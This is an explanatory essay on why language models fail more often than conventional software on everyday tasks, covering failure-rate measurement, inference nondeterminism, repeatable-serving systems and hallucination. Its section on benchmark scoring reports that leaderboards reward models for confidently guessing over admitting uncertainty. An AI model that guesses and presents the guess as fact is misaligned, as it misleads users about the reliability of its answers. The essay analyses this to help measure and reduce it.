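# Why language models are less reliable than conventional software on everyday tasks, and how to measure the gap

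## What makes a software tool reliable

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written request. People now use these models, through products like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for tasks such as adding up expenses, pulling dates out of contracts and tidying tables, which they once did by hand or with a calculator, spreadsheet, search engine or short script. The older programs follow fixed rules, so the same input gives the same output, and a user who has tried a formula on a few cases can usually stop checking it. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, and a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one. People call language models "unreliable" for several such reasons, which don't all matter for the same tasks.

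### Two ways to add up expenses

Suppose someone has forty emails, each reporting an expense from a work trip, and wants the total.

A conventional tool is a program that follows fixed, explicitly written rules. One example is a twenty-line script that adds up the amounts of money mentioned in a set of emails. It opens each email, looks for a pound sign followed by digits, stores the number, and adds up the stored numbers at the end. A programmer chose every step, and the script follows them in the same order each time. When it goes wrong, someone can find the line responsible. For example, the script always skips an email that reads "the taxi was forty pounds", because the email contains no pound sign.

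A language model totals the expenses by predicting text, not by following a list of steps written for the task. It splits the request and the emails into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses billions of numerical settings learned in training to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A selection step then picks one token, often with some randomness, and adds it to the text. This process repeats until the reply is complete. After "The total is £", the token "412" might have a probability of 90%, with "421" and "402" sharing most of the rest. The model easily handles "forty pounds". It may also detect that one email merely quotes an expense from another, which a script would need extra rules to do. But no rule guarantees that the sum is right. Many current assistants can write and run a small program to do the addition, but the model still has to read the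 emails.

### No failure without a specification

One of the forty emails mentions that the hotel has refunded an £80 deposit. The script adds the £80 to the total, but the model might leave it out or subtract it. Nobody can say which of these is a mistake until someone defines "total". Similarly, Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define a failure as a run whose outputs do not conform to the requirements, and they want the significant failures defined before measurement starts.

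*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) divides a task's specification into a description of what the task should achieve and a description of how to verify a solution. "Solve x³ − x = 0" supplies both, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. At the other extreme, the paper imagines a user who asks how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris, meaning a drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, and gets the flight time between the Italian and French cities. A programmer has to settle such questions before a script will run, while someone typing a request to a model can leave them open. That freedom is much of a model's appeal, but it also means that some of the failures counted against a model result from vague requests.

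A failure is an output that does not meet the tool's requirements. The failure rate is the share of uses, under stated conditions, that end in failure. For systems that run continuously, engineers instead count failures per hour or per year. The conditions matter because users differ in what they ask. A user's operational profile is the set of requests that user makes and the conditions under which they make them, with the frequency of each.

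Engineers usually define reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) starts from this definition, then adopts a quantitative version for language models from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025). This version defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a stated number of future tasks without failure, when each task is drawn independently from a given operational profile.

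In symbols, let P(x) be the share of a user's requests that are of kind x, and f(x) the probability that the tool fails on such a request. The failure rate is then

p = Σ P(x) · f(x)

and the reliability over n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the chance of getting through one task without a failure is 99%, and the chance of getting through a hundred is about 37%. The independence assumption is reasonable when each task starts in a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude long conversations and agents (models that carry out a task over several steps by using software tools), because there one outcome affects the next.

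The weights P(x) strongly affect the failure rate. In an example Zhao cites, the older model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. It would fail on about 13% of a user's questions if nine-tenths were of the easier kind, and on about 41% if nine-tenths were of the harder kind. A benchmark score is the proportion of correct answers on somebody else's fixed list of questions, so a user cannot predict from it alone how often the model will fail at their own work.

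### Four imaginary tools

Even for one user and one task, a single failure rate doesn't fully describe a tool's reliability. The tools in the table all add up expenses. Repeatability means giving an identical output when an identical input is run again. Consistency means always succeeding or always failing when the same task is repeated, whatever the wording.

| Tool | Repeatable | Consistent | Failure rate | What a user could rely on it for |
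|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always leaves out the last email | Yes | Yes, it always fails | 100% | Noticing that some of the other emails have changed, but never the total |
| Always gives the right total, in varying words | No | Yes | 0% | Any use by a human reader; a program that expects a fixed format may choke on it |
| Gives the right total on 95% of runs, at random | No | No | 5% | Rough figures, or work where a check is quick |
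| Goes wrong only on lists with foreign currency, which make up 5% of the lists | Yes | Yes | 5% | Every list in pounds, unchecked |

A script can be repeatable and still give the wrong answer every time. Changes in a language model's wording from run to run, which people sometimes object to, don't matter to a reader who only wants the total.

The two tools with a 5% failure rate differ in how predictable their failures are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that two agents can have the same accuracy even if one always fails on the same recognisable tasks and the other fails without any pattern. People can divide the work only with an agent whose failures they can foresee. A user of the currency-blind tool can do the foreign lists by hand and leave the rest to the tool, but a user of the randomly failing tool has reason to doubt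 every total, including the 95% that are right.

If the errors of the tool that fails at random are independent across runs, the user can run it three times and take the majority answer, which will be the right total about 99.3% of the time. Rerunning the currency-blind tool doesn't help, and its advantage depends on the user knowing about the currency problem. On first use, someone who doesn't know about the problem is no better off than with the other tool.

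### Conventional software has bugs too

Real programs often resemble the currency-blind tool before anyone has discovered the currency problem. They contain faults, which are defects in the instructions, and a fault causes a failure only on certain inputs. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes such failures as deterministic in the sense that a program that has failed once on an input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. (He adds that some failures are hard to reproduce in practice, for instance because they depend on what other programs on the same computer are doing.) Nobody knows when an input that triggers a fault will next turn up, so we need probabilities to describe the reliability of conventional software as well, even though nothing in the program is random.

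Testing cannot remove the uncertainty about whether a program will work. Musa and Ackerman note that all but the most trivial programs have vastly more input combinations than anyone could try, and that a combination that works may differ by a single bit from one that fails.

However, software with many bugs can still fail rarely. The best-known evidence is Edward Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products. Adams sorted faults into eight classes by how long each took, on average, to cause a failure. About a third were in the slowest class, with a mean time of 60,000 months, or 5,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) specifies that these are years of execution, so an organisation running 5,000 copies around the clock would encounter a given fault in this class about once a year.

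Littlewood reprints Adams's full results. Dividing each class's share of the faults by its mean time gives its share of the failures, assuming all the faults are present together. The results for the first of the nine products are below.

| Mean time for one fault to show itself | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,580 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
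| 158 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% |

Fewer than 2% of the faults account for about two-thirds of the failures. Zhao illustrates this by calculating that removing a hundred faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes one every five years prevents 0.2. The data are old, and *What do we know about software reliability?*, a 2020 post to a system-safety mailing list, calls the data set tiny, but also one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. Calculating a failure rate requires such usage records as well as a list of bugs, and they exist here because IBM charged by machine usage.

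### Spreadsheets

Spreadsheets are a harder test because ordinary users write the rules. A news report, *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024), attributes the widely repeated figure that 94% of business spreadsheets contain errors to research led by Pak-Lok Poon. The spreadsheet researcher Raymond Panko had earlier reached 94% by averaging seven field audits covering 88 spreadsheets. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) examined those audits in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* and found the average unreliable. Three of the seven were unpublished, and most explained little or nothing about what counted as an error. The largest, of 30 project-finance models, counted "issues" that auditors raised on first drafts, which the developers then revised six times on average. An older audit found errors in only 5 of 20 spreadsheets, and consultants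 told Panko that about 5% had serious errors. Powell, Baker and Lawson decline to give a rate of their own, but they note that no study of actual spreadsheets has found errors to be rare.

Still, a figure around 94% would not be surprising. *Correctness is not enough* (Pryor, 2008) gives the probability that a spreadsheet with n distinct formulas contains at least one error as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the proportion of distinct formulas that are wrong. If p is 1%, the probability is 63% for a hundred formulas and 95% for three hundred. *What We Know; What We Think* (Panko, 2008) puts human error rates in complex mental work at about 2% to 5%, so 1% is not a harsh assumption.

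*Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) measured how much spreadsheet errors affect results. Two researchers independently audited each of 25 working spreadsheets from five organisations, then took every suspicious item to the person who had built the spreadsheet. Of 381 items, 117 proved to be errors, and nine of the spreadsheets had none. Correcting 47 of the errors changed no result, often because the wrong cell held the same value as the right one. Of the 66 others whose effect the researchers could express as a percentage, 47 changed the result by less than 10% and four by more than 100%. The largest error in dollar terms exceeded $100 million. The developers had volunteered spreadsheets they understood well, so less careful work may be worse.

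These audits narrow the contrast with language models but don't remove it. Spreadsheet software hardly ever fails when the specification is the formulas as typed, but spreadsheets fail fairly often when the specification is what the business wanted to know. Many of these failures are silent errors, which nothing in the output signals. For example, Excel flags a division by zero but not a sum that refers to the wrong cells.

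The clearer difference is that a test or correction is more useful for later runs of conventional software than for those of a language model. A wrong formula stays in place until someone finds it, but a single repair then corrects the result for every later month. A programmer can also design software to treat different inputs as equivalent. In Zhao's example, a calculator that ignores spaces must give the same answer to "17+25" however the user spaces it. A language model is not guaranteed to give equivalent answers to two wordings of the same request, and correcting one wrong total does not help it with the next list of emails. A better prompt may help, but it takes another round of tests to find out.

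### The argument to be tested

The case that language models save little time on much everyday work runs like this:

1. Conventional tools rarely fail within their specification. (For spreadsheets that people build themselves, this holds only of the formulas as typed.)
2. Language models fail more often on the same tasks.
3. Their failures are often silent.
4. So a user who needs a right answer has to check the outputs one by one. (Someone who knew in advance where the model goes wrong could check only there.)
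5. For many tasks the verification cost, meaning the time and effort needed to find out whether an output is right, is about as large as the cost of doing the task.
6. Hence the model saves little time on those tasks.

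## Why the same request can produce different answers

Someone who asks a model twice to add up the amounts in the same forty emails may get £412 the first time and £421 the second. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the program that runs the model picks words partly at random. The rest comes from rounding errors, the way companies run one model for many customers at once, and changes to the models.

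### Sampling and temperature

Engineers call the random choice of the next token sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the leading candidates. The token probabilities come from scores that the model computes. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. Any other temperature raises each of them to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that after "The total is £" the model has only three candidates, with probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%:

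| Temperature | "412" | "421" | "402" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| 2 | 68% | 18% | 14% |

If £412 is the correct total, one run in ten at temperature 1 gives a wrong answer, even though the model ranks £412 first every time. The formula is undefined at temperature zero, so by convention that setting means always choosing the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding).

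Even if each token has only a small chance of differing from the most likely candidate, a long reply sampled at temperature 1 will usually contain some that do. Developers accept this because earlier research found that greedy decoding often produces dull, repetitive text, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes.

Sampling can be made repeatable. Computers generate "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence of numbers. If the model's probabilities were identical on every run, a user who could fix the seed or set the temperature to zero would always get the same text. In practice, the probabilities vary between runs, so the text can still differ.

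### Rounding and server load

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250. Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Language models add up a very large number of values, often in a 16-bit format called BF16, which rounds 1.00012 to 1.

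The order of addition changes because servers process requests in groups, called batches, to make full use of their chips. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four numbers, a, b, c and d, from one user's request. If that request is alone, the chip splits the work between two of its processing units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If three other requests arrive at the same time, the chip can keep each unit busy without splitting the work, so one unit adds the four numbers from left to right. The two results can differ in their last digits.

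The usual routines add numbers in a fixed order for a given batch size, but the batch size changes with how busy the server is. People often attribute the variation instead to the parallel parts of a chip finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs these models, and got exactly the same result each time. So a server can be fully repeatable given all the requests it receives, yet a customer can still get different answers to the same request because they can't control how busy the server is.

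Most of these differences are too small to change a word unless two candidates are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show two greedy runs of one question that diverged at such a near-tie. In one run "know" was more probable than "have", by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities on four models and found that those between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 shifted much less. Short answers made up of high-probability words are therefore the least affected. The same shifts occur at higher temperatures, where they add unintended variation to the intended randomness.

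Once one word in a reply changes, the model continues from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server, with 512 tokens per reply. The two versions of a reply typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched throughout. But in most of the replies that diverged, the second difference came almost immediately after the first.

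### How much changes at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct. The company did not count how many of the 80 versions contained mistakes, so the experiment shows how repeatable the replies were but not how often they were wrong.

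In three kinds of routine, the order of addition depended on batch size. The company then replaced these with batch-invariant versions, which keep the order fixed, and all 1,000 replies became identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

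In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan and colleagues tested whether such differences change scores as well as wording. They ran four small open models with greedy decoding in twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Results varied most for a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate working before it answers. Its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The standard deviation of its answer length on a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens.

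The 9.15-point accuracy figure amounts to fewer than three problems, since each problem in a set of 30 is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was only about 1 point, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere in the text. Hardware and batch settings can thus change the text of nearly every answer while barely moving the average score on a large test, but a stable average doesn't help someone who needs one particular answer.

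With 32-bit arithmetic, only 2.2% of the answers on the 500-problem set diverged. But 32-bit arithmetic doubles memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues also propose LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation, and fewer than 3.4% of its answers diverged.

### Repeatable systems in 2026

People who run a model on their own machines can now get repeatable output, within limits. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used free programs for running models, both have a repeatable mode built on batch-invariant routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's repeatable mode about two weeks after the Thinking Machines article.

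The modes that make output repeatable are slow. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode cut throughput (tokens processed per second) by 24% to 36%, and the mode applies to every request on the server. In one test, a server handling eleven requests normally produced 931 tokens a second, but only 415 when one of the eleven needed repeatable output. Zhao and colleagues report losses of up to 74% for vLLM's mode.

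Researchers have since found faster methods. LLM-42, built by Gond and colleagues at Microsoft Research, generates text at full speed and then recomputes recent tokens in blocks of a fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same. If a recomputed token differs, the system discards everything after the last match and continues from there. Only requests that ask for repeatability need the extra work, and in the test with eleven requests LLM-42 generated 911 tokens a second. CoRun processes each user's prompt separately, then fills every batch to the same size, with dummy entries if necessary. It was 15% to 324% faster than vLLM's repeatable mode, but slower when there was a single request and more than 64 places to fill, so it suits large jobs that keep the server full.

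When every request has to be repeatable, Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's repeatable mode on seven of eight workloads, while Zhao and colleagues found it slower than both CoRun and the batch-invariant baseline. The two groups used different baselines, and the amount of discarded work also depends on the model. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it ranged from 18% of tokens for one Qwen3 model to 45% for another.

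Some existing repeatable modes also do not always give repeatable results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the raw token scores that a model produced for the same text under different server conditions, such as larger batches or a long prompt read in several pieces. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's repeatable mode passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, every configuration of vLLM's and SGLang's repeatable modes had mismatches in every type of test. A mismatch in scores does not necessarily change the generated text, but it removes the guarantee of identical output. Their own system, Vosti, has a machine-checked proof that such conditions cannot alter the scores, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generates text faster than vLLM's repeatable mode but more slowly than SGLang's.

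Changing the hardware can still change the answer. Zhao and colleagues say that CoRun's guarantee does not extend across different hardware and software versions. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that LLM-42 and the batch-invariant routines also work only within one type of GPU.

### Hosted models

Most people use models hosted by a company, so they can't choose the software or hardware. On many recent models, they can't choose the temperature either. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that the model ignores custom temperatures, and Google tells developers to delete the setting from their programs. According to the reseller OpenRouter, Anthropic removed the setting with Claude Opus 4.7. In the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer posted an error message from a GPT-5 model that accepts only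 the default of 1.

For *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) sent 70 requests to seven commercial models in October 2026, each through two routes (for example, Anthropic's own service and Amazon's), for a total of fourteen deployments. Each request contained public documents about a blood glucose meter and one requirement, and asked for a label (satisfied, not satisfied or cannot determine), a reason and quoted evidence. Suzuki sent each request five times on each of two days. Eight deployments rejected a temperature setting of zero, four ignored it, and only the two routes to the older Claude Haiku 4.5 used it.

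Each of the fourteen deployments gave differing replies to at least one request, and twelve changed a label. For some of the deployments, the table shows how many of the 70 requests produced any difference within the first day.

| Model and route | Label differed | Cited passages differed | Any text differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
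| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 |

One requirement was that a study should include at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level on each. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a study with ten meters and answered "satisfied". In the next, it cited a different study, with five meters and two readings on each, and answered "not satisfied". In the other three runs that day, it answered "cannot determine". At most one of these labels can be right, so at least two of the five answers were wrong.

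Turning down the models' reasoning caused more labels to change on seven of the eight deployments that allowed it. As a control, Suzuki ran the open model Gemma 4 31B on his own machine in vLLM's repeatable mode, and all 700 replies were identical to the earlier ones for the same request. With the mode off and eight requests running at once, the text varied on 58 of the 70 requests and the label on five. The mode made the run 18% longer, a much smaller slowdown than the worst case in the CoRun tests. Suzuki works for a company that sells a repeatable document-checking system built around this model, but a customer can repeat the commercial half of the experiment without it.

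### Updates and retirements

Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs of each request on each day. But the label changed from the first day to the second for one request sent through one route and two sent through the other, although the model name stayed the same. A test on a single day would have made the labels look stable. Suzuki doesn't know why they changed. A company can change the hardware, the software or the model without changing the name. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI warns of small changes over time and has offered developers a code, the system fingerprint, that helps track them.

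Providers eventually shut down their models. OpenAI lists shutdown dates in July and August 2026 for several versions, including 10 August for gpt-5.2-chat-latest. Customers then have to move to another model and test it again, however repeatable the old one was. Old versions of conventional software also lose support, but an organisation that has a copy of a script can usually keep running it. The nearest equivalent for language models is to download an open model and archive it with its software and drivers, as Suzuki recommends, though this works only while suitable hardware lasts. European rules require manufacturers to keep technical documentation on medical devices for at least ten years, and on implants for at least fifteen.

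### The case for variability

Joshi and colleagues argue that engineers are wrong to apply conventional software's ideal of identical outputs to language models. A model represents a range of possible replies with different probabilities, and a single fixed reply hides that range. If a model would answer "satisfied" 55% of the time and "not satisfied" 45% of the time, greedy decoding returns "satisfied" on every run, which makes the model look more confident than it is. Methods that sample several lines of reasoning and take a vote also need those lines to differ. Safety testing needs variation too, because a greedy test may never produce a dangerous reply that turns up once in a thousand samples. An attacker who finds a prompt that defeats a repeatable model can also reuse it indefinitely.

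They therefore separate three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means that the output is identical to the last bit. Distributional reproducibility means that the frequencies of different replies stay the same over many runs. Semantic stability means that the meaning or the result of the task stays the same. They would prioritize the second and third over the first, which seems right for somebody adding up expenses.

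Much of their argument, however, counts against greedy decoding and one-run tests more than against repeatability. Zhao and colleagues tested CoRun at temperature 0.6 with a fixed seed, and its sampled replies were the same whether a request ran alone or in a batch of 32. With such a system, a tester can draw varied replies from a thousand seeds, count how often each answer occurs, and later replay any that went wrong. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether repeatability should be the default and which requests should carry the overhead. LLM-42 adds the overhead only to requests that need repeatability.

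Debugging is the clearest of those needs, and Joshi and colleagues accept it, along with regression tests (which check that a change has broken nothing) and some scientific audits. If a company edits its prompt and one answer in a test changes, it can tell from a single run whether the edit was responsible only if the output is repeatable. Suzuki makes a similar case for regulated work. An inspector could regenerate an old assessment from the stored documents and settings, and after an update the company could list which assessments had changed. Saving every output is cheaper and preserves what the reviewer saw, but it doesn't show whether the approved system still produces the same output.

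None of the regulations Suzuki cites requires identical output. The closest is a draft annex to the EU's rules on drug manufacturing, which would allow only models with deterministic output and keep language models out of critical uses. Its drafters have since discussed allowing generative models in some form.

### Repeated errors and reworded requests

A model that always gives the same answer to the same request can still be wrong every time, like the tool that always leaves out the last email. Qin and colleagues state that their definition of deterministic inference does not require correct output.

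A repeatable system can still give different answers when its hardware changes, because close decisions remain close. Suzuki's system gave the same labels every time on one type of GPU, but when he moved it to another type, 30 labels changed across the same 650 requests. A second machine of the new type reproduced the new labels exactly.

These guarantees cover only an identical request. Joshi and colleagues report that models that looked perfectly reliable on a standard prompt failed substantially more often when it was paraphrased or its parts were reordered. Adding a forty-first email to the forty also changes the request. The expenses script handles each email separately, so the extra one cannot affect how it reads the others. A language model processes all the emails together, so a correct total for the first forty does not guarantee that it will read them correctly again.

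## How often language models get everyday tasks wrong, and why

Some wrong answers come from variation between runs, but a model can also be wrong on every run. This usually happens because the model applies patterns learned from text, whereas a conventional tool would follow an exact procedure or look up a record.

### Counting letters and recalling birthdays

A program that counts the Ds in DEEPSEEK steps through the eight letters and returns 1. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked the same question ten times, answered 2 or 3 each time. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 7. These models receive a word as tokens (here D, EEP, SEE and K), so a model that answers at once gives a number without going through the letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the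 word out first and counts reliably. Better models can therefore avoid this mistake, and so can models that use a small program to count.

A database of birthdays returns nothing when it has no record of a person. A language model has no separate store of records to search, and it produces a date by the same calculation whether its training text gave the birthday a thousand times or never. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

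Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech explain them in two parts, one for each stage of training. Pretraining adjusts a model to imitate a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions.

### True training text, false output

The first part of the explanation is a proof that pretraining leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. It starts from a sorting task. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones drawn from the kind of text the model learned from, and half picked at random from all the plausible false ones. A language model can sort the pile because it gives every statement a probability. If there are E plausible false statements, label a statement "true" when its probability is above 1/E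 and "false" otherwise. Then

share of false statements in the model's output ≥ 2 × (share of the pile sorted wrongly) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of true statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model's own output clears the cutoff and how often real text does.

To see why, suppose first that a false statement clears the cutoff. The model then produces it with a probability above 1/E. Now suppose that some true statements fall below the cutoff. If δ is small, the model's output falls below the cutoff about as often as real text includes those statements. Most of that output is false, because there are few true statements and the model produces each one below the cutoff with a probability of at most 1/E.

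Pretraining tends to make δ small because it adjusts the model to fit the training text better. If δ were large, multiplying all the probabilities above the cutoff by a common factor and rescaling the rest would improve that fit.

For birthdays, the ratio of valid answers to errors (V/E) is tiny, since each person has one true date and 364 false ones. No pattern connects names with dates, so a model can't tell true claims from false ones about a birthday that its training text never mentioned. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthdays are missing from the text with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Then the chance that the next mention concerns somebody new is about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. A base model trained on that text should get at least roughly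 20% of birthdays wrong.

Facts that appear only once in the training data matter here mainly because counting them helps estimate how many facts are missing from it. The model may have memorised some of the facts that appear once. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because so many texts give it, so a user who asks about famous people will see far fewer errors than one who asks about local councillors.

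The full bound, for a share s of training examples that appear only once and N examples in total, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If s = 20%, E = 364 and δ = 0, the second and third terms together subtract about one percentage point with a billion examples, which leaves a guaranteed minimum error rate of about 19%. With a million examples, they subtract more than 12 points, and the minimum falls below 8%. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contains an earlier version of the result. The newer version also covers questions put to a model, and models that can answer "I don't know".

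Kalai and colleagues don't conclude that hallucination is inevitable, because a system would never hallucinate if it used a calculator, answered a fixed list of questions, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. But that system would imitate human text poorly, and pretraining is meant to produce a good imitation.

### Tests that reward guessing

The second part of the explanation is that post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine mark each answer right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score an admission of ignorance lower than a fairly good answer that contains hallucinations.

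Suppose a model can answer 70 of the 100 questions on a test correctly without guessing, and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it leaves the others blank, it scores 70 and gives no wrong answers. If it guesses, it gives 79 right answers and 21 wrong ones on average, and ranks higher on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers.

Deducting points for wrong answers changes the incentive. Let c be the probability that an answer is right, and k the number of points deducted if it is wrong. If a right answer earns one point, the expected score for answering is c − (1 − c)k, while "I don't know" scores zero. Answering raises the expected score only if c is greater than k/(1 + k). To make the cutoff equal to a chosen confidence t, the examiner sets k = t/(1 − t).

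| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays | Expected score for a guess at 30% confidence | Expected score for a guess at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The paper by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty for a 75% cutoff as 2 points, but its formula yields 3. Some human exams have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state the cutoff in each question's instructions. They think adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

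The proof concerns base models and facts with no pattern behind them, while most people use post-trained assistants, often with web search, so the 20% in the birthday example is not a forecast for any current product. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers systems that search, and a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

The evidence for the second part is also indirect. Kalai and colleagues show how benchmarks award points, but they don't train otherwise identical models under two scoring rules and compare the models' hallucination rates. A company can reward "I don't know" in its own training however leaderboards score that answer, though its model may then rank lower on them.

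Penalties also help only to the extent that a model's confidence tracks its chance of being right. OpenAI's published charts for GPT-4 show that confidence matched accuracy well on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less well after post-training. A model can also abstain too much. A user drafting a court filing may want answers only when the model is at least 90% confident, while someone looking for quiz ideas may prefer a guess. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on the use, which is partly why they want each question to state one.

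### Bad sources and incomplete requests

Models also make errors that don't come from rare facts or scoring. They can repeat mistakes from their training text. They can also get an unusual version of a familiar question wrong, such as the one about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. And a fact may have changed since it was written down, in which case search helps only if it finds the current page.

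Underspecified requests, like the earlier one about Venice and Paris, are a separate problem because only the user can supply the missing information. For example, "When is the deadline to register to vote?" has no single answer in the United States. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* points out that such rules vary between states and thousands of local jurisdictions, and change with every election. A model can ask which state the user means, but if it assumes one instead, it may give the correct deadline for the wrong state. Right-or-wrong tests make this worse because, as Kalai and colleagues note, they give no credit for asking for clarification either.

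The main tests of voting answers and job tasks provide little evidence of how often models fail because a prompt lacks necessary information, since the researchers wrote questions for a particular state or put everything needed into the prompt. Ordinary users may leave more out, and they could see higher failure rates for that reason alone.

### Facts and news

Kalai and colleagues give an example of language models answering a factual question wrongly without web search, but they don't measure how often this happens. In May 2025 they asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave a title and a year, and none got either right. The example covers only one obscure question, and the models are now old.

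The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of AI assistants on news with the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about current affairs in 14 languages. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The most common issues were sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, which affected 31% of answers. According to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*, Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

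The EBU and BBC also compared the BBC's share of the answers with those in an earlier BBC study and found that the proportion with significant issues had fallen from 51% to 37%. The assistants have changed again since October 2025, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026.

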